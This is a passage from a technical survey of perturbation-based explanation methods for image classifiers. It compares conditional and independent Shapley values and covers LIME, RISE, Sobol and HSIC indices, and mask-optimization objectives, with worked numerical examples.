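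The proof works for any filler because every pixel that the classifier uses keeps its real value. Conditional Shapley values lose this guarantee because they also remove other pixels, so an ignored pixel that remains in the image can influence the filler for a pixel that the classifier uses.

The same proof applies to whole regions, but not to the individual pixels in them. The sliding-window method of Zintgraf and colleagues gives every pixel in a window the same credit, so a pixel the classifier doesn't use can still get a nonzero score if it shares a window with one the classifier does use.

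The drawback of the guarantee, as the copied pixel shows, is that a pixel the classifier uses scores zero if the other pixels determine its value. Its score is also small if they predict it almost perfectly. In the earlier example, pixel brightness averages 120 and a neighbor at 200 implies a conditional mean of 196. If the missing pixel is actually 200 and the output is linear in its brightness, independent sampling scores it in proportion to 200 − 120 = 80 and conditional sampling in proportion to 200 − 196 = 4. This twentyfold difference comes entirely from the sampling method, and it probably explains why independent sampling gave higher scores to predictable pixels in the ostrich and saxophone photographs. A low conditional score is therefore poor evidence that the classifier ignores a pixel.

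### The case against conditional Shapley values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used the copied-pixel function as their main counterexample in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They were responding to SHAP, a popular software package. Lundberg and Lee, who created SHAP, defined its scores with conditional sampling but used independent sampling as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that independent sampling was the right definition, and that researchers who tried to estimate the conditional version more accurately were making SHAP worse.

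Their argument is causal. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Two features may be linked in the world, but a programmer can set either input without changing the other. To find what some inputs do to the output, one sets those inputs and lets the rest vary as they normally would. Because setting an input by hand gives no information about the others, there is nothing to condition on, and the resulting average is the one that independent sampling computes. *Explaining by Removing*, in which Covert and colleagues defend conditional removal, instead treats the output as a statement about the world, where one feature carries information about another.

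In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object that conditional Shapley values violate an axiom they call Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature the model doesn't use. This happens in practice as well as in toy examples. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven still received nonzero conditional values. In a fairness audit, such a score could suggest that a model uses a feature when it doesn't.

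They also found that the conditional values depend heavily on how the distribution is estimated. Suppose we condition by keeping only the training examples that match the remaining features exactly. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient, so the first feature restored gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Accepting near matches helps, but the scores changed with how close a match had to be. The problem is more severe for photographs, since even a small patch rarely has an exact duplicate. Their scores will therefore partly reflect the image model used to fill in the removed pixels.

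Sundararajan and Najmi recommend Shapley values with a fixed filler, which satisfy the Dummy axiom. They acknowledge that on images the filler is likely to produce unrealistic mixtures of black and real pixels.

### The case for realistic inputs

Independent sampling can combine pixels from two handwritten digits. The resulting image is usually off-distribution, meaning that it lies outside the data manifold, the small part of the input space that contains real examples. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider such unrealistic inputs the clearest reason to avoid independent sampling.

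To show that independent sampling produces wrong explanations, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In most points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden bit. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite bit. An outlier detector classified every point correctly, and an explanation counted as wrong unless those five features had the five highest Shapley values. With independent sampling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional sampling made far fewer errors. Independent sampling did worse because it can mix features from a point whose hidden bit is 0 with features from a point whose hidden bit is 1, which creates a new outlier. The detector therefore often reported an outlier even when the five features that made the original point unusual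 were missing.

This is good evidence that unrealistic fillers can mislead. However, Frye and colleagues knew the exact conditional distribution because they designed the data, and nobody knows it for photographs.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then fine-tuned it to respond less to the input for sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. Its independent Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while its conditional value stayed similar to the original network's. The zero accurately describes what the new network does with that input, though Frye and colleagues regard it as a failure because the two networks treat people almost identically. The conditional value shows that the predictions still vary with sex through other features, which an auditor should also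 know.

Frye and colleagues also computed Shapley values for every pixel of some MNIST images of handwritten digits. The conditional maps followed the pen strokes and marked important empty areas, while the independent maps were fainter and more spread out. The conditional maps are therefore easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful to the network. Because pixels along a stroke can be predicted from one another, conditional Shapley values could highlight the whole stroke even if the network used only part of it.

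They estimated the conditional outputs in two ways. First, they trained a generative model to fill in the masked pixels, which inpainting models can also do. Second, they trained another network to predict the classifier's output from a partly masked image. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average output over all images that fit the visible pixels, which is what conditional sampling estimates. On MNIST, this second network had a mean squared error of 0.012, against 0.026 for the generative model and 0.045 for independent sampling. It also needed about a tenth as many runs as the generative model for the same precision. *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2023) applied the same idea to car insurance claims, using a single network to cover all subsets of features.

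### True to the model or true to the data

As a classifier's outputs approach the true class probabilities, the conditional output $u(S)$ approaches the true probability of the class given the pixels in $S$. Frye and colleagues present this as a strength, because the Shapley values then show which features predict the label. However, any two classifiers that output the true probabilities also get the same explanation, even if they use different inputs.

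*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the right choice between conditional and independent sampling depends on what one wants to explain. In the first of its two applications, a model predicts whether loan applicants will default, and rejected applicants want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with the independent ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost bound to happen, because for a linear model the independent Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the amount the model's output falls when feature $i$ is set to its average.

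The second application is a search for genes that affect how leukemia cells respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than independent values did, because they also assigned credit to genes the model had left out. This suits a biologist who is using the model only to find the genes. But independent values also recovered more genes when Chen and colleagues switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so part of the benefit does not require conditional sampling.

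Someone debugging an image classifier usually wants to know which pixels the classifier uses. If butterflies are more likely in photographs that contain leaves, a conditional Shapley map can highlight the leaf even when the classifier uses only the butterfly's pixels. Independent sampling avoids that error, but it tests the classifier on spliced photographs, which the classifier may handle differently from real ones.

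Researchers have not settled on one version of Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, and *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) fills in missing features from similar training examples to avoid implausible inputs. For images, *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) still defines Shapley values with a fixed filler for missing features. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey write that how a missing feature is defined is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley method, and they ask researchers to report that choice.

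### Recovering the credit that single removals miss

Blücher and colleagues keep conditional removal in PredDiff. In their test with correlated features, as the correlation became perfect, Shapley values split the credit evenly while PredDiff's single-feature scores went to zero. They prefer the zeros because any nonzero score must come from the model. Some of the missing credit can reappear when PredDiff splits the effect of removing two regions into their separate effects and a joint effect.

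The separate effect of a region, called its main effect, is the change in output when one replaces that region with a filler chosen without regard to the other region, which is kept. Ignoring the other region made no difference in the earlier example of a function that outputs 1 if either input is 1, because those inputs were independent, but it matters for the copied pixel. Removing both pixels lowers the average output from 1 to ½. The main effect of the first pixel is ½, because its filler no longer has to match the second. The main effect of the second pixel and the joint effect are both 0, so the three parts add up to ½ and all the credit goes to the pixel that the classifier uses. But the calculation again includes the impossible image (0, 1), so PredDiff recovers the credit by giving up some of the realism of conditional sampling.

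Blücher and colleagues tried this on an MNIST classifier, dividing each image into about 50 superpixels. For an image of a 5, the highest-scoring superpixel was in the open white space, and it had a strong joint effect with the corner of the stroke around it. They infer that the network recognizes a 5 partly by the combination of that space and the corner. For randomly chosen digits, PredDiff and Shapley maps looked broadly similar when both used the same conditional filler, and PredDiff's joint effects often accounted for part of any difference.

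PredDiff also needed fewer runs of the classifier. On 50 digits, its scores came close to their long-run values within 50 runs per superpixel, while the Shapley values were still noisy after several hundred. In a synthetic test with a known right answer, Blücher and colleagues also found that PredDiff matched that answer better, which fast convergence alone does not guarantee.

PredDiff also has the advantage of filling only the regions under study. Most terms in a Shapley value require filling a large part of the image, and Blücher and colleagues point out that this is hard to do realistically, even with a good generative model. In practice, conditional Shapley values may therefore also depend on the classifier's response to unrealistic images.

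## Averaging over random masks: LIME and RISE

LIME and RISE hide many randomly chosen parts of an image at once, repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, and estimate each part's effect from how the classifier's output varies. Like Shapley values, they can detect redundant evidence, because some masks hide all the redundant pieces together. Both normally fill the hidden parts with a plain color and need only the classifier's outputs, not its weights or gradients.

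### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for any classifier. For images, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into $d$ superpixels with a standard segmentation algorithm.
2. Make $n$ altered copies. In each copy $x_i$, switch a random set of superpixels off by painting them gray. Write $z_{ij} = 1$ if superpixel $j$ stays on in copy $i$, and 0 if it is off.
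3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the target class, $f(x_i)$.
4. Give each copy a weight $\pi_i$ that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the superpixels that are on.
6. Color each superpixel by its coefficient in that model.

With a constant term $w_0$, steps 4 and 5 amount to

$$\min_{w_0,\,w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Bigl(f(x_i) - w_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_{ij}\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, x_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

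where $D$ is a distance between the images and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The 2016 version also limited the number of superpixels with nonzero coefficients. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, describe the current defaults: ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients slightly, typically 1000 copies, and each superpixel's own average color as its filler.

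One of the first examples of LIME used a photograph to which Google's Inception network gave the labels "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, and LIME's map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Each map took about ten minutes to compute.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people find a fault in a classifier. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's maps, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is good evidence that LIME can reveal a large and simple fault, but snow is an easy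 case because it covers whole superpixels and is easy to recognize once highlighted.

LIME can't reveal every kind of fault. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of superpixels can explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME's linear model may also fit the classifier's outputs badly, but users can measure its error on the altered copies and report it with the map.

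### How close the copies are to the original

The weights in step 4 are meant to make the map describe the classifier's behavior near the original image, which only works if some of the copies are near it. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) shows that with many superpixels, almost none are. If each of 100 superpixels has an even chance of being off, a copy usually has 40 to 60 off, and only about one copy in 25,000 has 30 or fewer off. A sample of 1000 copies will probably contain none of these, so weighting can't favor them. The fitted model then describes how the classifier treats half-gray images, which are off-distribution.

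The problem comes from how the software draws its samples. Ribeiro and colleagues originally chose how many superpixels to keep at random, with every number equally likely, and then chose which ones, which regularly produced lightly masked copies. The software instead flips an independent coin for each superpixel, as Lindl and colleagues describe, so it rarely produces such copies.

### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) uses a grid of random masks instead of superpixels and an average instead of a linear model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, objected that superpixels may not capture the right regions. They also avoided masking pixels independently, because small scattered changes can alter a classifier's output a lot and there are far too many such masks to sample well. For a 224-pixel image, RISE makes each mask as follows:

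1. Fill a 7 × 7 grid with ones and zeros, each with probability ½.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 × 256 pixels, so that each cell is 32 pixels wide and the values between cells change gradually.
3. Cut out a 224 × 224 area at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction.

It then multiplies the image by the mask, runs the classifier and records the target class's probability. The score of a pixel is the average probability over the masks that keep it:

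$$s(i) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1\right] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M_i]} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M^{(n)})\, M_i^{(n)}$$

Here $M_i$ is the mask's value at pixel $i$, $N$ is the number of masks and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. As Covert and colleagues note, the first expression is exact only for masks of ones and zeros. Enlarging the masks introduces values in between, so the score is a weighted average. Multiplying by the mask sets removed pixels to zero. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that if the mask is applied after preprocessing, these zeros often correspond to gray, not black.

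Petsiuk and colleagues used 4000 masks for VGG and 8000 for ResNet-50. In one photograph of sheep, ResNet-50 also predicted "cow", and the map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep. They suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared the methods with two new scores, deletion (lower is better) and insertion (higher is better), which track the class probability as pixels are removed or restored in the order the map ranks them. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, LIME 0.122 and 0.694, and Grad-CAM 0.123 and 0.677. But RISE used 8000 samples and LIME only 1000, which may explain part of RISE's lead over LIME. They also counted how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. For VGG on the Pascal VOC photographs, this happened 87% of the time with RISE and 80% with the best of the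 methods that use the network's internals. For ResNet-50, two of those methods did slightly better than RISE. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that this test may not reflect what caused the prediction.

### Why the background gets a high score

A RISE score is an average probability, not a change in probability, so a pixel with no effect still gets a positive score. Suppose an image has three cells, where $a$ and $b$ show parts of the object and $c$ shows background. The classifier outputs 1 if $a$ or $b$ is visible and 0 otherwise. Each mask keeps each cell with probability ½.

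If a mask keeps $a$, the output is always 1, so $a$ scores 1, and so does $b$. If a mask keeps $c$, the output is 1 unless both $a$ and $b$ are hidden, which happens a quarter of the time. So $c$ scores ¾ even though it has no effect on the output. The average output over all masks is also ¾, and subtracting it gives the background the correct score of 0.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
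| Removing one cell at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | 1 | 1 | ¾ |
| RISE minus the average output | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| LIME with equal weights | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when either of two object cells is visible and 0 when both are hidden. Removing one cell at a time misses the object entirely because of saturation, since the other cell keeps the output at 1. With all four masks weighted equally, LIME fits the model ¼ + ½$a$ + ½$b$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 for a visible cell and 0 for a hidden one. The constant term absorbs any background offset, which keeps it out of the cells' coefficients. These coefficients are useful as average effects, but the model predicts 1.25 for the full image, where the true output is 1, because no linear model can represent "either one is enough".

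A constant offset across the whole map doesn't change the ranking of its pixels, but it amplifies the sampling noise when the number of masks is limited. RISE divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel, not the actual number. Out of 4000 masks, about 2000 should keep a given cell, but by chance 2030 may keep it. If the classifier nearly always outputs 1, that cell's score is then 1.5% too high, whether or not the cell affects the output.

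Now suppose the object has five cells and any one of them is enough for the classifier to recognize it. The object cells score 1 and the background cells score 31/32, a gap of about 0.03. With 4000 masks, the standard error of each score is about 0.016, half the gap, so some background cells will score higher than some object cells. Subtracting the average output from each output before summing would reduce the background's standard error to about 0.004. Subtracting the average from the finished map would remove the background's offset but leave the noise. Petsiuk and colleagues show examples in which RISE found the important features but also marked the background, which they attribute partly to the limited number of masks. The offset probably made this worse.

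### The finest detail a map can show

With a 7 × 7 grid, neighboring pixels nearly always appear and disappear together. The random shift moves the cell borders, so the finished map looks smooth, but it can't reliably separate features much less than 32 pixels apart. A 14 × 14 grid would halve that distance but need more masks for equally clear results, because it has 196 cells instead of 49 and hiding a smaller cell usually changes the output less. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends reporting the number, size and stride of the masks with every RISE map.

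In a LIME map, every pixel in a superpixel has the same score, so the map's outlines come from the segmentation algorithm, not the classifier. A sharp outline around a dog doesn't mean that the classifier used the dog's outline. *LIMEcraft* (2021) describes images on which segmentation fails, including noisy pictures, partly covered objects and zebra stripes. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that LIME's default, quickshift, marked more irrelevant areas than the alternatives. This finding is about plausibility, but it also shows that the map depends on the segmentation algorithm.

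Superpixel borders also weaken the removal. Lindl and colleagues found that quickshift often leaves a thin rim of the object outside the superpixel, and that the shape of a plain patch can reveal the removed object. Filling a superpixel with its own average color hardly changes it if the color was already even. They tried eight plain-color fillers on a photograph of a band-aid, and none of the resulting maps ranked the band-aid first, though LIME with inpainting did. Their evidence that the band-aid mattered to the classifier was a gradient map, which only measures sensitivity to small changes.

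### How many masks are enough

The standard error of an average over $N$ random masks falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the noise takes four times as many masks and model runs. *GeoXplain* (2026) measured this for RISE on weather-forecasting models by comparing maps from independent sets of masks. The average correlation between maps rose from 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1024. This is close to the 0.67 predicted from the 32-mask result if the noise variance is proportional to $1/N$. The same calculation gives about 0.89 with 4000 masks. The measurements covered only nine cases, and the figures for an image classifier could be quite different.

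*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) compared RISE maps made with fewer masks to maps made with 10,000. Across 500 ImageNet photographs, the rank correlation was 0.65 with 1000 masks and only 0.73 with 7000, which suggests that the 10,000-mask maps had not converged either.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that LIME's maps also concentrate around a fixed limit as the number of samples grows, and derived a formula for it. Taking more samples therefore reduces the differences between repeated runs, but not the effects of the filler or the segmentation, because the limit depends on both. Garreau and Mardaoui also found that LIME's scores are similar to integrated gradients summed over each superpixel.

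### Sobol indices and HSIC

Fel and colleagues replaced RISE's average with a measure of variance called the total Sobol index. It is the share of the output's variance that involves a given cell, either alone or in combination with others:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\setminus i}}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}\left(f \mid M_{\setminus i}\right)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The numerator is the variance caused by varying cell $i$ while every other cell is fixed, averaged over the settings of the other cells. In the three-cell example, hiding $a$ changes the output only when $b$ is hidden, so the numerator for $a$ is ½ × ¼ = ⅛. The total variance is 3/16, so $a$ and $b$ each score ⅔ and $c$ scores 0. Half of each ⅔ comes from the interaction between $a$ and $b$.

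To estimate the index, the method draws two sets of $N$ masks. For each cell, it copies that cell's values from the second set into the first, runs the classifier again and averages the squared changes in output. This takes $N(d + 2)$ runs for $d$ cells. With an 11 × 11 grid and $N = 32$, this is 3936 runs, about half as many as RISE uses for ResNet-50. The masks can dim a cell partway and come from a sequence designed to cover the possibilities evenly. At 1000 runs, the method's map had a rank correlation of 0.8 with its own 10,000-run map, compared with 0.65 for RISE. At 7000 runs, the method's correlation was 0.97. Its deletion scores were slightly better than RISE's on four ImageNet classifiers.

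A variance is never negative, so evidence against the class scores as highly as evidence for it. Fel and colleagues offer a version that gives each cell's score a sign, based on how the classifier's output changes when that cell alone is removed. In the three-cell example, that removal changes nothing, so the sign is zero and the object's score becomes zero. A real classifier would rarely give exactly zero, but when evidence is redundant, the sign could depend on tiny and possibly meaningless changes in the output.

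Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, reduced the cost further with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. It compares the whole distribution of outputs when a cell is visible with the distribution when it is hidden, and is zero only if the two are the same. With $n$ masks, the estimate for one cell is

$$\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

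where $K$ records which pairs of masks agree on that cell, $L$ records how similar each pair's outputs are, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The same $n$ runs serve every cell, so there is no factor of $d + 2$. Novello and colleagues used 764 or 1536 runs on a 7 × 7 grid. The smaller number took about 1 second per image on ResNet-50, compared with 8.4 for RISE.

HSIC had better deletion scores than RISE on all four classifiers, but RISE had better insertion scores. Novello and colleagues suggest that RISE does better on insertion because its maps are more spread out. HSIC can also measure the joint effect of two cells beyond their separate effects. In a photograph of a puma, the left and right whiskers had a joint score of 9.2, while the most important single cell, near the eye, scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues chose such images to illustrate the method, and not every image had strong interactions.

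Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, consider random-mask methods only moderately faithful and prefer to search directly for the best regions. They support this partly with insertion scores, which such a search comes close to optimizing.

### How much the settings change the map

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much saliency maps change when a setting of the saliency method changes but the image and classifier stay the same. They used 1735 ImageNet photographs and compared the maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The table gives averages for two standard classifiers. The meaningful perturbations method searches for a small region whose blurring lowers the class score.

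| What changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: patch width 53 pixels to 52 or 54 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Occlusion: patch width 29 pixels to 5, 17, 41 or 53 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Meaningful perturbations: random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Bansal and colleagues rescaled LIME's maps by their largest value but not the others. Even so, rerunning LIME with a different seed gives a noticeably different map. In the occlusion experiments, changing the patch width by even one pixel affected how well a map located the object. The localization error varied by about 0.09 around an average of 0.35 for GoogLeNet, and by about 0.12 around an average of 0.46 for ResNet-50.

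Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of patch width using a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because the visible part of the ball was enough for the prediction. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches gave maps that highlighted an area bigger than the ball. The right patch width therefore depends on the size of the relevant feature, which is usually unknown.

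They also compared how much different settings affect a method's average insertion score. For LIME, changing the number of superpixels had 130.5 times the effect of changing the seed. This ratio understates the seed's effect on any one map, because random differences largely cancel when averaged over 1735 images. If the differences are independent, averaging shrinks them by a factor of about 42, so the ratio for a single image could be as low as 3. For meaningful perturbations, changing the blur radius, and therefore the filler, had 16.6 times the effect of changing the seed. With ResNet-50, a wider blur made the maps noisier and more scattered.

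### Switching off activations instead of pixels

All the methods above show the classifier an image with something painted over it. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, instead hide a region inside the network. Their algorithm for convolutional networks, ConvAD, takes the original image and a mask:

1. Apply a convolutional layer as usual.
2. For each position in the layer's output, compute what fraction of the positions it depends on are visible.
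3. Mark the position as hidden if that fraction is no higher than a threshold, which the experiments set to 0.
4. Set the activations at hidden positions to zero before the next convolution, and repeat with the updated mask.

The method needs no retraining, and if the mask hides nothing, the output is exactly that of the original network. But some information leaks through. With a threshold of 0, a position stays on if any part of its window is visible, so positions along the border still respond to some hidden pixels. Leakage should be worst for masks with many small holes, such as those LIME makes from small superpixels. Unlike LIME and RISE, the method also needs access to the network's internals.

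Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD on three networks with 150 images from each of three datasets. For each image, they looked for a small set of pixels sufficient to keep the prediction. For a photograph of an ibex, four different fillers gave sets that the network still classified as "ibex" but that contained no part of the animal. ConvAD's set included part of it. When they pasted the sets onto 100 other backgrounds, ConvAD's sets kept the original class more often than those found with fillers, and no single filler was best for every network and dataset. When pasted onto photographs of other classes, even ConvAD's strictest sets kept the original class only about 20% of the time.

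Pasting is a useful check because it uses the unmodified network, and the results suggest that ConvAD's sets depend less on one particular filler. But replacing activations with zero is still a choice of filler. Later layers may rarely receive large blocks of zeros when the network processes real photographs, in which case the off-distribution problem occurs inside the network instead of at its input.

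## Searching for the smallest region that decides the prediction

Finding important regions with random masks is slow, because most of the masks hide some of the object and some of the background. One can instead search for a single mask that changes the prediction while altering as little of the image as possible. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) formulates this search as a loss that gradient descent can minimize. Unlike LIME and RISE, this method needs the classifier's gradients.

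### The deletion and preservation objectives

A mask $m$ gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with the filler. Intermediate values mix the two, so the class score has a gradient with respect to the mask. Fong and Vedaldi considered a constant color, random noise and blur as fillers, and later methods use the same objectives with filler from a generative network.

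Write $\Phi(x; m)$ for the altered image and $f$ for the probability of the target class. The deletion objective is to find the smallest region whose removal makes that probability fall:

$$\min_m\ \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f(\Phi(x; m))$$

The sum $\lVert 1 - m \rVert_1$ measures how much of the image the mask deletes, and $\lambda$ sets the price of deleting it. The preservation objective is to find the smallest region that keeps the probability high when filler replaces everything else:

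$$\min_m\ \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f(\Phi(x; m))$$

The two objectives can select different regions. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are two equally large parts of an object:

| The classifier outputs the class if | Smallest region to preserve | Smallest region to delete |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ or $b$ is visible | $a$ alone, or $b$ alone | $a$ and $b$ |
| $a$ and $b$ are both visible | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ alone, or $b$ alone |

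In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) use a photograph of seals as an example. A small region showing part of one seal's face, with its whiskers, was enough to give the prediction a probability above 90%. To destroy the prediction, the mask had to remove a much larger region containing the evidence for all the seals.

### The loss term by term

Fong and Vedaldi found that the plain deletion loss produces misleading masks, so they added two safeguards, a smoothness penalty and a small random shift of the image:

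$$\min_m\ \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[f(\Phi(x_\tau; M))\right]$$

Here $m$ is a grid of 28 × 28 cells. Enlarging it by a factor of eight and blurring it with a standard deviation of 5 pixels gives $M$, the full-size mask that alters the image.

- **Mask size:** the total amount deleted, with $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$.
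- **Total variation:** the differences between neighboring cells, each raised to the power $\beta = 3$ and then added up, with $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$.
- **Class score under jitter:** the probability of the target class, averaged over random shifts $\tau$ of 0 to 3 pixels between the image and the mask.

The filler is a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The search starts from a blurred disk in the center of the image, just large enough to cause 99% of the drop from blurring the whole image. It then takes 300 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, while prediction difference analysis needs hundreds of thousands of runs for the same image.

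The masks look soft because of how the loss terms are weighted. If the sums run over the 784 cells of the small grid, deleting every cell adds only 0.08 to the loss, while removing the class can lower it by almost 1. A sharp edge between a kept cell and a deleted one adds 0.01, as much as deleting 100 cells. Spreading that edge over four equal steps cuts its penalty to a sixteenth, because each step of ¼ adds only 1/64 as much as the sharp edge. A gradual boundary therefore adds much less to the loss than a sharp one, wherever the object's outline lies.

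### Swirls on a cup and marks in the sky

Fong and Vedaldi show two masks that failed to explain the network's prediction. In a photograph of a cup, the mask put structured swirls along the rim. In a photograph of a pole, it left the pole in place and put sharp marks in the sky. GoogLeNet had classified both photographs correctly with high confidence, but it no longer recognized either with the masks applied. The masks satisfied the deletion objective by fooling the network, so they do not show which part of the photograph it relied on.

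Dabkowski and Gal produced a more extreme case from a photograph of a tabby cat. Their mask changed the pixels so little that a person could hardly see the difference, yet the classifier no longer recognized the cat at all. The result is an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to cause an error, except that a mask made the alteration.

A simplified calculation shows why gradient search finds such patterns. Suppose that lowering the mask slightly at one pixel changes the class score by $+g$ or $-g$ with equal probability. Doing this at a random half of the 50,176 pixels typically changes the score by about $158g$, because most of the effects cancel. But the gradient gives the sign for every pixel, so the search can lower the mask only where that reduces the score. The score then falls by about $25{,}000g$ in total, whether or not those pixels show the object.

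Now suppose that all pixels in each 8 × 8 block must share one mask value. The positive and negative effects largely cancel within each block, and the largest possible drop shrinks to about $2500g$. Removing a face still has its full effect because a face fills whole blocks. The coarse grid therefore suppresses adversarial patterns much more than real evidence, as long as the evidence is larger than a block.

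Each of the other safeguards also removes some detail:

- Jitter spoils any pattern that depends on exact alignment with the pixels. It also blurs the effect of real details only a few pixels wide.
- Total variation makes swirls and speckles expensive, along with the outline of anything thin or intricate.
- Blur as a filler can't create the sharp contrasts that a constant color can. The marks in the sky came from a constant filler, with the same penalty weights as the standard settings. But blur leaves smooth objects partly visible.

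Fong and Vedaldi found that their maps were poor when the object was very small, and they blame the size and total-variation penalties.

They also tested whether the finished masks still depended on fine patterns. They blurred the masks further, reduced them to on-off shapes and applied them to 5000 ImageNet photographs with all three fillers. The class score fell quickly each time. This is good evidence that the safeguards work on average, because an adversarial pattern would rarely keep its effect after both the simplification and a change of filler.

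One mask revealed a possible fault in the classifier. In a photograph labeled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon but not the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the label's probability more than blurring the jar did. Fong and Vedaldi looked at some training photographs and found more spoons than jars, which is a plausible explanation. But a brown jar also stays more recognizable than a thin spoon when blurred, so testing with a second filler would have made the comparison stronger.

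### Fixing the area in advance

The loss adds up a probability, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. Doubling $\lambda_1$ gives a different mask, and nothing in the problem determines which mask is right. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid this by choosing the area first. For a fraction $a$ of the image, they look for the mask that best preserves the raw class score $S_c$:

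$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \lVert m \rVert_1 = a|D|}{\arg\max}\ S_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of sufficiently smooth masks. The mask's size and roughness are now constraints, so only the class score is left to optimize. The method repeats the search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% and reports the smallest area, $a^*$, whose score is at least that of the original image.

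To enforce the area, Fong and colleagues sort the mask's values and compare them with a list with the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. For example, a mask of four pixels with a target area of 50% should sort to (0, 0, 1, 1). If it sorts to (0, 0.2, 0.9, 1), the penalty is $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.05$. This penalty also has a weight, but the weight only has to be large enough to make the mask meet the target. They start it at 300 and double it twice during 1600 steps.

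Smoothness needs a different trick, because ordinary blurring would turn a small region of ones into a faint smudge. They replace the weighted average in a blur with a maximum:

$$m(u) = \max_v\ k(u - v)\, \bar m(v)$$

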